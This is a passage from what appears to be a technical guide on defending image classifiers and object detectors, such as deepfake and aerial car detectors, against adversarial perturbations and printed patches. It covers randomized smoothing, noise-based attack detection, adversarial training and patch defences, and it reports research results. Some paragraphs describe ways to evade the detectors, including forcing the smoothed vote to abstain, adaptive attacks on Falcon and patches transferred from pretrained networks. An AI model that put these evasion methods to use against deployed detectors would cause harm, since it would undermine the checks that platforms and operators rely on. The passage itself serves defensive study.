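If the top label has at least 60% of the probability and no other label has more than 10%, the radius is 0.19. The simpler formula gives only 0.06, because it assumes one other label gets all the remaining probability. Cohen and colleagues used the simpler formula in practice because one other label usually did get most of it.

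If missed synthetic images are worse than false alarms, an operator could report every image for which more than 20% of the copies are labelled synthetic, instead of requiring a majority. By the formula above, an image with 90% of its copies labelled synthetic then stays reported up to a distance of 0.53 instead of 0.32. But a real photograph with 10% of its copies labelled synthetic is protected from a false alarm only up to 0.11 instead of 0.32. Lowering the detection threshold involves the same trade-off.

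### The linear detector and the limit of sampling

Smoothing does not make the linear detector from the earlier sections more robust. Noise raises and lowers its logit equally often, so the majority vote always matches the prediction for the image without noise. The typical synthetic image is still at an L2 distance of 2 from the boundary, and a change of 0.02 per pixel, which has the same L2 length, still brings it to the threshold.

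With exact probabilities, the theorem gives a radius of 2 at every noise level. A system that estimates the probabilities by sampling gets a smaller radius. Even if all 100,000 noisy copies get the same label, the lower bound on that label's probability at 99.9% confidence is 0.001^(1/100,000), or about 0.99993, which limits the radius to 3.81σ.

| σ | Copies labelled synthetic | Radius guaranteed by 100,000 copies |
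|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | practically all | 0.95 |
| 0.5 | 99.997% | about 1.8 |
| 1 | 97.7% | 1.97 |

Using more copies raises the limit very slowly. A radius of 4σ takes about 218,000 copies, and 5σ takes about 24 million. Raising the limit by adding more noise takes less computation, but a neural network usually becomes much less accurate as the noise grows.

These radii are small compared with the common L∞ budget of 8/255. Changing every value of a CIFAR-10 image by that amount gives an L2 length of about 1.74, so a system with σ = 0.25 and 100,000 copies can never guarantee its answer against all such changes. On a 224 by 224 colour image, the same change has a length of 12.2. A radius of 0.5 covers a change of one brightness level to about 16,000 of that image's 150,528 values.

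### Preparing the base model

The noise is much larger than the perturbations it protects against. On a CIFAR-10 image, noise with a σ of 0.25 typically has a length of about 14. An ordinary network wasn't trained on images this grainy and may label them almost at random. The theorem still holds for such a network, but the vote will often be wrong or too close to give a useful radius.

Cohen and colleagues therefore trained the base model on images with the same noise. Training with a different σ reduced the number of images with correct, guaranteed labels, and too little noise seemed to do more harm than too much.

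An operator who cannot retrain a model can add a second network, called a denoiser, that removes most of the noise from each copy before the model classifies it. The guarantee still applies because the theorem assumes nothing about the base model, so the two networks together can be treated as one base model. Recent systems often use diffusion models, image generators trained to remove noise, as denoisers. On ImageNet, *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025) has to run a denoiser with 552 million parameters and a classifier with 305 million for every noisy copy.

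### The cost in accuracy and time

Certified accuracy at a radius r is the share of test images that the system labels correctly with a guaranteed radius of at least r. At r = 0, it is ordinary accuracy. This table gives Cohen and colleagues' CIFAR-10 results.

| σ | r = 0 | r = 0.25 | r = 0.5 | r = 1.0 | r = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 83% | 60% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.25 | 77% | 61% | 42% | 0% | 0% |
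| 0.5 | 66% | 55% | 43% | 22% | 8% |
| 1.0 | 47% | 41% | 34% | 22% | 14% |

The zeros at small σ come from the sampling limit. At σ = 1, the system loses about half of its ordinary accuracy to gain a guarantee at 1.5, still below 1.74, on one image in seven.

On ImageNet, the best certified accuracy was 49% at a radius of 0.5, 37% at a radius of 1, and 19% at a radius of 2. The paper's summary table attributes the 19% to σ = 0.5, but 100,000 copies cannot guarantee a radius above 1.91 at that noise level. The detailed results attribute it to σ = 1, where ordinary accuracy was 44%.

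Certified accuracy can be misleading without ordinary accuracy. *Revisiting Certified Defense with Differential Privacy on Vision Transformers* (2026) points out that a model that always gives the same answer is certified at every radius. A deepfake detector that labelled everything "real" would have a certified accuracy of 50% on a balanced test set at any perturbation size, while catching no fakes. An operator should therefore also measure certified accuracy on synthetic images alone.

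Finding the radius took 15 seconds per CIFAR-10 image and 110 seconds per ImageNet image on a 2018 graphics card. A platform that spent 110 seconds on each of 100,000 daily uploads would need about 127 such cards. Voting with 100 copies took 0.15 seconds per image, so one card could process the same uploads in about four hours. On ImageNet with σ = 0.25, this vote was right on 65% of images and abstained on 12%. With 10,000 copies, it was right on 69% and abstained on 1%.

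An attacker can also make the quick vote abstain without exceeding the guaranteed radius. On the linear detector with σ = 0.25, a change of 0.0195 per pixel leaves 58% of the noisy copies labelled synthetic. The majority is still correct, but a vote among 100 copies abstains about 96% of the time. The attack succeeds if the platform publishes images unchecked when the vote abstains. Using 10,000 copies would settle this vote, but an attacker could still move the image closer to the boundary.

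### Recent attempts to lower the cost

A single noise level σ suits only some images, because a low σ cannot guarantee large radii and a high σ loses accuracy at small ones. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* varies the noise between images and reports strong results at both small and large radii, with a modest increase in computing time. Varying the noise requires care because the original proof compares two noise distributions of the same width, and without safeguards an attacker might influence the choice of σ.

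*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) replaces much of the sampling with a calculation and reports that certification is almost ten times as fast. On CIFAR-10, it measures a perturbation by its L1 length, the sum of the absolute changes to all values. Certified accuracy is 84.3% at an L1 radius of 0.5 and 76.1% at a radius of 3, compared with 69.8% and 29.2% for an earlier method. The gains are large, but both radii are far smaller than the L1 length of about 96 that results from changing every value by 8/255. The calculation also treats the network as linear around each image, so the reported radii depend on how accurate that approximation is.

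The older approach based on differential privacy, which was first developed to protect personal data, still gives much smaller radii. In *Revisiting Certified Defense with Differential Privacy on Vision Transformers*, adversarial training raised certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 8.3 percentage points at a threshold of 0.05 and by 10.7 at 0.10. At 0.20, certified accuracy was zero with or without adversarial training.

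*LipNeXt* (2026) presents a competing kind of network whose output cannot change faster than a fixed rate as the image changes. This gives a guarantee without sampling. The paper criticises smoothing because a small share of its certificates, typically less than 0.1%, may be wrong, and each one requires thousands or tens of thousands of runs of the network.

The risk of a wrong certificate is fairly easy to reduce. Lowering it from one in a thousand to one in a million reduces the largest possible radius only from 3.81σ to 3.64σ, and doubling the number of copies restores the radius. Computing time is a more serious objection, especially for a camera that must process many frames per second.

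### Median smoothing for boxes

Voting works for labels, but an object detector also outputs coordinates. Chiang, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Detection as Regression*, take the median rather than the mean of each coordinate over the noisy copies, because a few extreme values can move the mean a long way.

Suppose that in an image 640 pixels wide, the left edge of a box averages 100 across the noisy copies, with at most 7.5% of its values below 96 and at most 7.5% above 104. The noise has a σ of 0.25 and the attacker has an L2 budget of 0.36. Because the guarantee for the mean depends on the full range of possible values, it ensures only that the mean stays between about 5 and 427.

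The guarantee for the median depends only on how closely the values agree. If h_q is the value below which a share q of them lie, then under any perturbation shorter than ε the median stays between

h_q with q = Φ(−ε/σ) and h_q with q = Φ(ε/σ)

Here these are the 7.5th and 92.5th percentiles, so the median stays between 96 and 104. The proof applies the smoothing theorem to the question of whether the coordinate is below a given value. (In practice, the percentiles also need a margin for sampling error.)

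Chiang and colleagues bound all four edges in this way and check every combination of their extreme positions to find the worst overlap with the true box. If the true box is 100 by 100 pixels and each edge of the predicted box can be up to 4 pixels off, the worst overlap is 0.85. The box counts as certifiably correct if this overlap exceeds a chosen limit. They treat the class label as a fifth coordinate, which is certified only if its lower and upper bounds are the same.

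The detector may also return different numbers of boxes for different copies, and in different orders, so the system matches the boxes before taking medians. It sorts them by position or score and groups them by label or by the cells of a 3 by 3 grid. The grouping keeps a dog detected in only some copies from disrupting the results for a car. Where a copy lacks a box, the system fills the gap with infinity, so in this example a box can be certified only if the detector finds it in at least 92.5% of the copies.

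The method uses a denoiser, so the detector needs no retraining. Chiang and colleagues applied it to YOLOv3, Mask R-CNN and Faster R-CNN. It also covers non-maximum suppression, because it treats the whole detector as a single function. But the example's L2 budget of 0.36 is small. Changing every value in a 640 by 480 colour image by 8/255 gives an L2 length of about 30, more than 80 times that budget.

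A printed patch usually exceeds such a budget as well. Ma, Aldeen and colleagues (2025), in *DISPATCH*, defend against patches by having a diffusion model redraw the whole image in two passes. The system then replaces only the regions that changed most. They report a mean average precision of 89.3% under hiding attacks and good results under adaptive attacks, but these results do not guarantee protection against other attacks.

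### Noise as a test for tampering

Noise can also help an attack detector find perturbed images. An attack that minimises its perturbation usually leaves the image close to a decision boundary, where a little noise can change the label again. Most clean images are further from the boundary, so it takes more noise to change their labels.

For the linear detector, this works when an attack stops just past the decision boundary. If the attack stops at a logit of −0.1, noise with a σ of 0.25 changes the label of about 34% of the copies. The same noise almost never changes the label of the typical clean image, whose logit is 2. But an attacker who uses the full budget of 8/255 reaches a logit of −1.14, where the noise changes fewer than one copy in 100,000. The attacked image is then more stable than a clean image with a logit of 0.5, which changes label in about 2% of copies.

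Shen, Bi and colleagues, in *Constructive Noise Defeats Adversarial Noise*, a paper presented at the NDSS security conference in 2026, tried to improve this test by tailoring the noise to each image. Their attack detector, Falcon, needs only the labels and confidence scores that a commercial service returns. It has three parts:

1. One network compresses the image and another reconstructs it. The difference between the original and the reconstruction becomes the noise pattern. It consists mostly of fine detail that matters little for classifying a clean image, and in an attacked image it should include part of the perturbation.
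2. A third network chooses the strength of the noise. Its training rewards strong noise but penalises large changes to the image.
3. Falcon submits the image to the service with and without the noise. It adds 1 to the image's suspicion score if the label changes, plus a smaller amount that depends on how much the confidence scores change, and flags the image if the total is too high.

The developers train all three networks on clean images only. The noise is computed from the image rather than drawn at random. Replacing it with plain Gaussian noise cut the detection rate on ImageNet from 90% to 51% for one attack and from 94% to 48% for another, both at a 5% false alarm rate.

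### Falcon on commercial services

Shen and colleagues tested Falcon on image-recognition services from six companies, using 100 clean images and four attacks that do not need access to the model. They also tested a detector that adds Gaussian noise to about 1,000 copies of an image and checks whether the label changes.

| Service | Attacks caught by Falcon, 5% false alarms | Attacks caught with Gaussian noise, 11–15% false alarms |
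|---|---|---|
| Baidu | 94–96% | 68–76% |
| Tencent | 86–91% | 65–72% |
| AWS | 79–86% | 59–71% |
| Azure | 78–87% | 63–73% |
| Alibaba | 86–90% | 64–72% |
| Google | 85–90% | 65–73% |

Falcon caught more attacks with fewer false alarms and needed only two queries per image. On Baidu's service, it took 1.6 seconds per image, compared with about 700 seconds for the Gaussian method.

With only 100 clean images, a measured false-alarm rate of 5% is consistent with a true rate between about 2% and 11%. Even if the true rate is exactly 5%, a detector checking 100,000 uploads, 100 of them attacked, would raise almost 5,000 false alarms and correctly flag about 80 attacked images.

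### Why Falcon does not give a guarantee

Shen and colleagues also designed adaptive attacks for an attacker with full knowledge of Falcon, and ran them on their own network instead of the commercial services. Restricting the perturbation to the regions most important for classification hardly helped the attacker. Attacks were more effective when their loss included terms that weakened Falcon's noise and kept the service's confidence scores stable.

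Falcon did worst on a network with 1,000 classes when Falcon had trained on images from only ten of them. It caught about 82% of ordinary projected gradient descent and Carlini–Wagner attacks there, but only 52% to 53% of the adaptive versions. An attacker who made four independent attempts, each with a 48% chance of evading Falcon, would succeed at least once 93% of the time. In practice, attempts on the same image may succeed or fail together, which would lower that figure.

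A stronger attack could do better than those tested on Falcon, just as Carlini and Wagner's second attack on the randomised attack detector did far better than their first. An attacker with a copy of Falcon's networks can also compute its noise for any image in advance. However, larger budgets helped the adaptive attacks only slightly. Under one of them, raising the budget from 8/255 to 75/255 lowered Falcon's AUROC from 0.914 to 0.875.

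The paper includes a theorem that, under two assumptions, some noise strength usually exists that changes the label of an attacked image but not that of its clean version. The assumptions are that a clean image is usually further from the boundary than its attacked version, and that the noise pushes attacked images towards the boundary more strongly than clean ones. An attacker can try to violate both. The first assumption held for 95% to 96% of images under AutoAttack in the researchers' tests, but an attack that aims for a point further from the boundary may break it. The theorem also does not guarantee that Falcon's third network will choose a suitable strength.

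Falcon is also unreliable on visible patches, which can move an image well past the boundary. It is unreliable, too, on images unlike those it was trained on. After training on general photographs from ImageNet, it caught 94% of attacks on similar photographs but only 34% of attacks on faces. After training on faces, it caught 7% to 16% of attacks on three sets of general images. An operator would have to train and test it on the kind of images the service receives.

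### Guaranteed detection and false alarms

*Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives conditions under which an attack detector is certain to catch every successful perturbation within an L2 budget. Like *LipNeXt*, it uses a limit on how fast the classifier's output can change. An attacker who can move an image only a short distance cannot push it far past the decision boundary, so the system can reject every image close to the boundary.

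On the linear detector, an attacker with an L2 budget of 1 can change the logit by at most 1. Rejecting every image with a logit between −1 and 1 therefore stops every attack that would have flipped a correct classification. This is the same as rejecting images classified with confidence below 0.73, and it rejects about 16% of clean images. If the attacker can instead change each pixel by up to 8/255, the rejected range would have to extend from −3.14 to 3.14, which would include 87% of clean images.

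For an ordinary neural network, nobody knows a useful limit that holds for every image, so Zhang and colleagues estimate one around each input. On a CIFAR-10 network, their attack detectors rejected every successful attack the researchers tried within the budget, but the guarantee covered only 62% to 82% of those attacks.

The false-alarm rate depended on the budget and the model. With an L2 budget of 0.5, one of their attack detectors flagged 93.6% of clean images on an ordinary CIFAR-10 network. Adversarial training of the classifier reduced this to 32.2%, while the attack detector still caught at least 99% of attacks. On a vision transformer for ImageNet, they caught every attack with 3.6% false alarms, but with a smaller budget of 0.1. On a 224 by 224 image, that budget is enough to change only about 650 of the 150,528 values by one brightness level.

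## Training on worst-case perturbations

Adversarial training uses computed perturbations instead of random noise. The developer attacks the model throughout training and adjusts its weights so that it labels the attacked images correctly. Stutz and colleagues described adversarial training in 2020 as the standard way to make networks robust. It can also make a confidence threshold more useful, because it makes confident errors harder to produce.

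### A minimum over a maximum

The training problem has two parts, one inside the other:

minimise over w the average over (x, y) of [ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(f(x + δ; w), y) ]

Here w stands for the model's weights, x for a training image, y for its label and L for the loss. The inner maximum is the attack, a search for the perturbation δ within the budget that raises the loss most. The outer minimum is ordinary training, except that it lowers the loss on attacked images.

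For a linear detector, the inner maximum has an exact solution. The worst perturbation lowers a synthetic image's logit by ε times the sum of the absolute weights. Three invented detectors in the section on noise training had weights with the same L2 length, so noise training penalised them equally. The next table shows how a budget of ε = 8/255 affects a synthetic image with a logit of 2. The loss is the negative logarithm of the score, and before the attack the loss is 0.13.

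| Non-zero weights | Sum of absolute weights | Logit after the worst perturbation | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 of size 0.01 | 100 | −1.14 | 1.42 |
| 100 of size 0.1 | 10 | 1.69 | 0.17 |
| 1 of size 1 | 1 | 1.97 | 0.13 |

Adversarial training therefore moves the model away from the first set of weights, which noise training has no reason to do.

The budget determines which cues the model can use. In the two-cue example, the faint cue is 0.05 in synthetic images and −0.05 in real ones. An attacker with a budget of 0.1 can reverse it, so any weight on it raises the worst-case loss. The best model ignores the faint cue and is right on 90% of images, clean or attacked. A model trained without attacks is right on 100% of clean images and none of the attacked ones. With a budget of 0.03, the attacker can only shrink the cue to 0.02, so a model can rely on it and be right on every image, clean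 or attacked. A developer who sets the budget higher than necessary may lose accuracy with no benefit.

### The loop and its cost

A neural network's inner maximum has no formula, so the developer approximates it with projected gradient descent:

1. Draw a batch of training images.
2. Hold the weights fixed and run the attack on each image.
3. Hold the perturbations fixed and adjust the weights to lower the loss on the attacked images, using their original labels.
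4. Draw the next batch and compute new perturbations, because the old ones may no longer work on the changed weights.

Ordinary training needs one forward and one backward pass per image, and every attack step adds another of each. Stutz and colleagues used 40 attack steps, so each attacked image needed 41 passes of each kind. In their main version, they attacked only half of each batch, which lowered the average to 21 of each per image. At that rate, a training run that ordinarily takes one hour would take about 21 hours.

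### The loss of clean accuracy

Training on a mixture of clean and attacked images usually gives better clean accuracy but less robustness than training on attacked images alone. The next table gives Stutz and colleagues' results with an L∞ budget of 0.03. Clean error is measured before any rejection, and robust error is measured at a threshold with their usual acceptance rate of 99%.

| Training | CIFAR-10, clean error | CIFAR-10, robust error | SVHN, clean error | SVHN, robust error |
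|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 8.3% | 100.0% | 3.6% | 99.9% |
| Half of the images attacked | 16.6% | 62.7% | 3.4% | 56.0% |
| All images attacked | 19.4% | 59.9% | 5.9% | 48.3% |

Adversarial training at least doubled the clean error on CIFAR-10, but the mixture caused no such increase on SVHN. Of the nine models in the comparison, a variant of adversarial training called TRADES had the lowest robust error on CIFAR-10. It misclassified 43.5% of the attacked images it accepted, and its clean error was 15.2%. The TRADES network had 46.1 million weights, compared with 4.3 million for the networks in the table, so its size may explain part of the difference.

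One reason for the lost accuracy is that the model can't rely on fragile but informative cues, as in the two-cue example. Stutz and colleagues describe another reason. Suppose two images with different labels lie exactly ε apart, and one of them makes up 70% of the data. Adversarial training requires the model to give each image's label everywhere within ε of it, including at the other image. The model can't do this for both, so it does best by giving both images the more common label, which is wrong 30% of the time. An ordinary model could classify both correctly.

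### Perturbations outside the training budget

An adversarially trained network resists the attacks used in its training but may have almost no resistance to others. On MNIST, the network trained on the half-and-half mixture had a robust error of 1.7% at its training budget of 0.3 and 100% at a budget of 0.4.

Changing the norm has a similar effect. The SVHN network trained with an L∞ budget of 0.03 had a robust error of 99.4% against perturbations with an L2 length of up to 2. A perturbation of length 2 spread evenly over the 3,072 values of an SVHN image changes each value by 0.036, only slightly more than the training budget. But an L2 attacker can also concentrate most of the change in a few important pixels, which the L∞ budget ruled out during training.

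Developers can train a network on several norms at once. One CIFAR-10 network in the same comparison was trained on L∞, L2 and L1 attacks, with an L2 budget of 0.5. Its robust error at an L2 length of 2 was 88.5%, compared with 98.4% for the half-and-half network trained only on L∞ attacks. It was still vulnerable to most attacks beyond its training budgets.

Stutz and colleagues suggest that the training target causes the problem. Adversarial training trains the model to answer confidently and correctly for perturbations up to the edge of the budget, but sets no target for larger ones. The model cannot sensibly stay confident in one label in every direction, since larger perturbations would eventually produce images of other things.

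### Why tolerance to small changes does not cover patches

A patch changes few pixels, but it can change each of them completely. If a developer could make the 10,000-pixel linear detector ignore every change of up to 8/255 per pixel, the usual L∞ attack would have no effect. A patch over 5% of the image could still change 500 pixels by about 0.5 each, which would lower the logit by 2.5 and make the detector miss the typical synthetic image.

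Stutz and colleagues tested a similar attack that can change only the border of an image. On MNIST, the border was two pixels wide and covered about a quarter of the image. The half-and-half network's robust error rose from 1.7% under the L∞ attack it had trained on to 73.7% under the border attack. On CIFAR-10, it rose from 62.7% to 78.7%. On SVHN, it fell from 56.0% to 33.6%, perhaps because the house number is usually in the middle of the image.

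A defender who expects patches therefore has to train on patches or remove them before detection.

### Which loss to attack when training an object detector

Developers have to choose which of the attacks described earlier to train an object detector against. Training on hiding attacks, which lower the scores of boxes on real objects, prepares the detector for attempts to make it miss objects, while training on fabrication attacks prepares it for attempts to cause false detections.

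Gittings, Schneider and Collomosse, in *Defending Object Detection Networks Against Adversarial Patch Attacks*, trained against fabrication. They used a second network, a generator, to draw patches, and alternated between two updates:

- They adjusted the generator to minimise the detector's full standard loss, with a false label claiming that an object of a chosen class was at the patch. Extra terms favoured smooth patches in printable colours.
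- They adjusted the detector to minimise the same standard loss with the true labels, on both clean and patched images.

The patches covered 5% to 25% of the image and were placed at random positions and angles. The generator kept changing along with the detector. Gittings and colleagues contrast this with an earlier defence that trained on a fixed collection of patches, which they do not consider true adversarial training.

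They then computed new patches by optimising pixels directly, either on the original public network (a transfer attack) or on the defended network (a white-box attack). The table gives mean average precision over ten classes, before and after the defence. ResNet-50 and the larger ResNeXt-101 are backbones, which turn the image into features for the rest of the detector.

| Detector and backbone | No patch | Transfer attack | White-box attack |
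|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN, ResNet-50 | 41.8 → 41.4 | 3.9 → 33.1 | 3.9 → 5.6 |
| Faster R-CNN, ResNeXt-101 | 45.3 → 44.4 | 4.5 → 36.6 | 4.5 → 7.3 |
| RetinaNet, ResNet-50 | 40.6 → 40.8 | 3.5 → 30.9 | 3.5 → 4.4 |
| Mask R-CNN, ResNet-50 | 42.6 → 42.2 | 4.0 → 28.3 | 4.0 → 7.9 |
| Mask R-CNN, ResNeXt-101 | 45.7 → 45.5 | 4.4 → 40.6 | 4.4 → 14.9 |

The defence barely reduced accuracy on clean images and stopped most of the damage from transferred patches. Much of the remaining loss under transfer comes from covering part of the picture, since patches of random noise reduced the undefended detectors' precision to between 33 and 39. Patches computed on the defended detectors still worked well. Gittings and colleagues think the generator probably did not produce a wide enough range of attacks. Their results with another style of patch support this, as the defence raised the precision of Faster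 R-CNN with ResNet-50 under transferred patches of that style only from 4.8 to 9.7.

### The pretrained backbone

Developers usually make an object detector by taking a network trained on a large public dataset and fine-tuning it on their own images, as Gittings and colleagues did. The larger backbone performed better under white-box attack in both pairs in the table, but two pairs are too few to establish a rule.

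A fine-tuned detector can also have the same weaknesses as the pretrained network it was built from. *ARMOR* (Wang, Lau and colleagues, 2026) studied a YOLOv3 detector for cars in aerial images. A patch computed on the pretrained detector lowered the average confidence in the cars from 0.96 to 0.36 on a version fine-tuned for one camera, below the usual detection threshold of 0.5. Anyone who can download the pretrained network can therefore prepare an attack on detectors others build from it.

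Wang and colleagues point out that robust pretrained models may not be available for object detection, so the obvious remedy of starting from a robust backbone may not be possible. Training a robust detector from scratch takes far more labelled images than most sites have.

### Hiding cars from an aerial camera

Wang and colleagues tried adversarial training against an attacker who prints a patch and puts it on the roof of a car. They found the training highly unstable and got poor results in every setting. They had only 843 labelled images, all from a fixed camera above a side street, and used 780 for training and 63 for testing.

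Their own method, ARMOR, uses random patches instead of computed ones. It has three phases:

1. Fine-tune the detector on the site's images in the usual way.
2. Continue on images in which everything outside the labelled boxes is black and every car has a patch of random pixels in the middle of its box.
3. Add the original images back, so that the detector does not learn to report anything that isn't black.

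The researchers also varied the weather and light in the training images. They tested each detector with a transfer patch, computed on the pretrained network, and a defence-aware patch, computed with knowledge of the defence and its parameters. The table gives the average confidence in real cars as the researchers added each component. Average precision measures how well the scores separate cars from everything else, and its best value is 1.

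| Training | No patch | Transfer patch | Defence-aware patch | Average precision, defence-aware patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 0.89 | 0.18 | 0.11 | 0.27 |
| + weather changes | 0.96 | 0.36 | 0.14 | 0.95 |
| + random patches | 0.96 | 0.52 | 0.25 | 0.92 |
| + black backgrounds | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.59 | 0.30 |
| + original images again (ARMOR) | 0.92 | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.97 |

The other defences tested, which included randomized smoothing, image compression and a method that finds and masks patches, reached only 0.31 to 0.48 under the transfer patch and 0.14 to 0.30 under defence-aware patches. Smoothing fell to 0.46 even with a patch of random pixels, which fits the argument that tolerance to faint noise does not carry over to patches.

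Random patches helped, but black backgrounds brought the largest gain under the defence-aware patch, even though the attacker's patch is on the car. Wang and colleagues argue that removing the background makes the detector learn the features of cars themselves. As evidence, they report that the detector's internal features varied along slightly fewer dimensions after ARMOR training (1.64 compared with 1.74). That difference is much smaller than the variation between samples, which was over 0.5 for both detectors. They also compared ARMOR with the pretrained detector rather than the fine-tuned one, so ordinary fine-tuning could account for some of the change.

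In the second row of the table, average confidence was only 0.14 but average precision was 0.95, so the cars still scored higher than nearly everything else in the images. An operator with a much lower detection threshold would have found many of them, though an attacker who knew about the lower threshold could keep optimising the patch.

Wang and colleagues also started the defence-aware attack from a random pattern instead of the transfer patch, which lowered ARMOR's average confidence to 0.48, just under the detection threshold. The main reported figure of 0.62 is therefore not the worst case.

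ARMOR's advantage over ordinary fine-tuning carried over to other conditions. With printed patches on real cars, average confidence was 0.75 for ARMOR and 0.38 for the fine-tuned detector. With defence-aware patches on 541 images of a car park, taken from a moving drone, ARMOR averaged 0.71 and the fine-tuned detector 0.43. But ARMOR did worse on motion-blurred cars without a patch, where its confidence was 0.65, compared with 0.95 for the fine-tuned detector. If an operator's camera is shaky or fast-moving, the defence might therefore do more harm than attackers would.

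### Repainting the patch

A defence that cleans the image before detection does not require retraining the detector. DISPATCH, a diffusion-based method by Ma and colleagues, masks the image in a checkerboard pattern on its first pass and masks the opposite squares on its second, so the model always fills in squares from their surroundings. It then measures how much each pixel changed, smooths the differences and sorts the pixels into two groups to choose which ones to replace.

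The sorting always produces two groups, even if the image has no patch, so DISPATCH also repaints parts of clean images. Ma and colleagues expect this to do little harm because the new content resembles ordinary training data, whereas a method that blanks out suspicious regions can erase real objects. DISPATCH lowered the attack success rate to 24.8% against patches meant to create false objects of any class. It requires a diffusion model trained on suitable clean images, which a site with a few hundred pictures may not have.

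### Confidence after adversarial training

An attacker can easily find inputs that an ordinary network misclassifies with enough confidence to pass any threshold. *Reinforcing Adversarial Robustness using Model Confidence Induced by Adversarial Training* (Wu, Jang and colleagues, 2018) shows why adversarial training changes this.

If a network gives a wrong label a confidence of p, at most 1 − p is left for the right label. The cross-entropy loss is then at least −ln(1 − p), which is 2.3 for a confidence of 0.9 and 4.6 for 0.99. Confident errors are expensive, so a network with a low average loss cannot have many of them:

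share of images with an error of confidence p or more within the budget ≤ (average worst-case loss) / (−ln(1 − p))

If the average worst-case loss is 0.5, an attacker can find an error of any confidence for at most 72% of images, an error with a confidence of 0.9 for at most 22%, and one with a confidence of 0.99 for at most 11%. Even moderately successful adversarial training therefore limits confident errors more than less confident ones. Squared loss limits confident errors less effectively because it never exceeds 1, however confident the error is.

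Wu and colleagues tested this on Mądry and colleagues' hardened CIFAR-10 network, which was trained with a perturbation budget of about 0.03. For each of 1,000 correctly classified images, they tried every wrong label and searched for the perturbation that made the network most confident in it. The table gives the share of images for which they found an error that passed the confidence threshold.

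| Network | Budget | No threshold | Threshold 0.90 | Threshold 0.99 | Clean images accepted at 0.90 and 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardened | 0.010 | 11% | 2.2% | 0.0% | 87% and 73% |
| Hardened | 0.015 | 14% | 5.4% | 0.3% | 90% and 76% |
| Hardened | 0.020 | 21.7% | 14.7% | 3.8% | 90% and 75% |
| Hardened | 0.030 | 34.7% | 29.7% | 16.0% | 90% and 77% |
| Ordinary | 0.010 | 99.3% | 99.1% | 98.9% | 97% and 93% |

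The threshold did not help the ordinary network, even at the smallest perturbation budget. On the hardened network, a threshold of 0.90 removed four-fifths of the errors at a budget of 0.010, but only a seventh at 0.030. The operator also had to reject at least one in ten correctly classified clean images.

The figures for the largest budget are probably too low. Mądry and colleagues' attack made the same network misclassify almost half of the images it had originally classified correctly, compared with 34.7% here. In a separate test with another attack, Wu and colleagues found errors with a confidence of at least 0.9 for 26 of 300 images (9%) and inferred that the true share was at most 19%. The count from a single attack method could not support that upper limit, and their search with ten random starts found such errors for 29.7% of correctly classified images.

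They also tried to correct doubtful answers instead of rejecting them. Their method searches near an input for the point where the network is most confident, then uses that point's label. Tramèr's construction similarly searches for an image that the system accepts. At a budget of 0.010, they made 9,000 attempts to push images towards particular wrong labels, and 352 changed the label. The search recovered the right label in 94 of those cases, but gave a wrong label in 27 cases where the attack had failed.

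Wu and colleagues concluded that a perturbation budget of 0.03 is too large for adversarial training. They suggested training the model to be confident only close to each training image and to have low confidence further away.

### Targets that fade with distance

Confidence-calibrated adversarial training, the method of Stutz and colleagues, puts a similar idea into practice. It differs from the ordinary loop in two ways. The training attack looks for the most confident wrong answer, as their test attack does. The training target then depends on how far the attack moved the image:

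target = λ · (true label) + (1 − λ) · (equal probability for every label), with λ = (1 − min(1, ‖δ‖∞/ε))^ρ

Stutz and colleagues set ρ to 10, which makes the target fade quickly. With ten labels, it gives the true label the following probabilities:

| Size of the perturbation | λ | Target for the true label |
|---|---|---|
| none | 1 | 100% |
| 1% of the budget | 0.90 | 91% |
| 10% of the budget | 0.35 | 41% |
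| 50% of the budget | 0.001 | 10.1% |
| the full budget | 0 | 10% |

The network thus learns to be confident about clean images and to favor no class for images at the edge of the budget. Favoring no class is also reasonable beyond the budget, so the network is more likely to extend this behavior to perturbations absent from training. When Stutz and colleagues gradually blended a handwritten 2 into a 7, their network's confidence dropped quickly between the two digits. An adversarially trained network stayed highly confident throughout, even on blends that were neither digit.

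The method also removes the conflict between two differently labelled images that lie ε apart. At that distance, the target no longer gives either label more weight, and the network can learn both labels correctly from the clean half of each batch.

This table compares the robust errors of the new method and adversarial training on the half-and-half mixture. Both networks were trained only on L∞ attacks with a budget of 0.03, and the acceptance rate is again 99%.

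| Attack | SVHN, adversarial training | SVHN, fading targets | CIFAR-10, adversarial training | CIFAR-10, fading targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L∞, 0.03 (used in training) | 56.0% | 39.1% | 62.7% | 68.4% |
| L∞, 0.06 | 88.4% | 53.1% | 93.7% | 92.4% |
| L2, length 2 | 99.4% | 29.0% | 98.4% | 52.2% |
| L1, length 24 | 99.5% | 31.7% | 98.4% | 58.8% |
| L0, 10 pixels | 73.6% | 3.5% | 74.4% | 23.0% |
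| Repainted border | 33.6% | 3.7% | 78.7% | 66.1% |

Fading targets helped most against kinds of attack that neither network had trained on. On SVHN, they did better in every row. On CIFAR-10, they did slightly worse on the attack used in training (the paper's text gives 67.9% instead of 68.4%) and hardly better when that attack had twice the budget. TRADES did much better than fading targets on the training attack (43.5%) but worse at an L2 length of 2 (70.9%).

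Clean accuracy also fell less. On CIFAR-10, the clean error before rejection was 10.1%, compared with 16.6% for adversarial training and 8.3% for an ordinary network. Among accepted images, it was 6.7%, slightly below the ordinary network's 7.4%.

The networks also differed on random noise that an attacker had perturbed to raise the model's confidence, the weakness Hein and colleagues had studied. On SVHN, 86.3% of these images passed the threshold of the adversarially trained network, while none passed that of the network trained with fading targets.

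The measured robust errors are less certain for this method than for adversarial training. On SVHN, the best single attack on the adversarially trained network gave a robust error of 52.1%, close to the 56.0% from all the runs combined. For the network trained with fading targets, as mentioned earlier, the best single run found far fewer errors than all 84 runs combined, so further attacks might well find more. An operator who adopts the method should expect to put much more effort into testing it.

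Stutz and colleagues also tried rejecting more clean images, using thresholds that accepted 98% and 95% of the correctly classified ones, but the robust error improved only slightly.

### Rejecting images whose label is easy to flip

Robust training also reduces the false alarms of the attack detectors from Zhang and colleagues. Their guarantee limits the margin of an attacked image, which is the lead of the predicted label's output over the next highest. If the margin changes by at most L for each unit of L2 distance, an attacker who moves an image a distance d first has to use up the clean image's margin:

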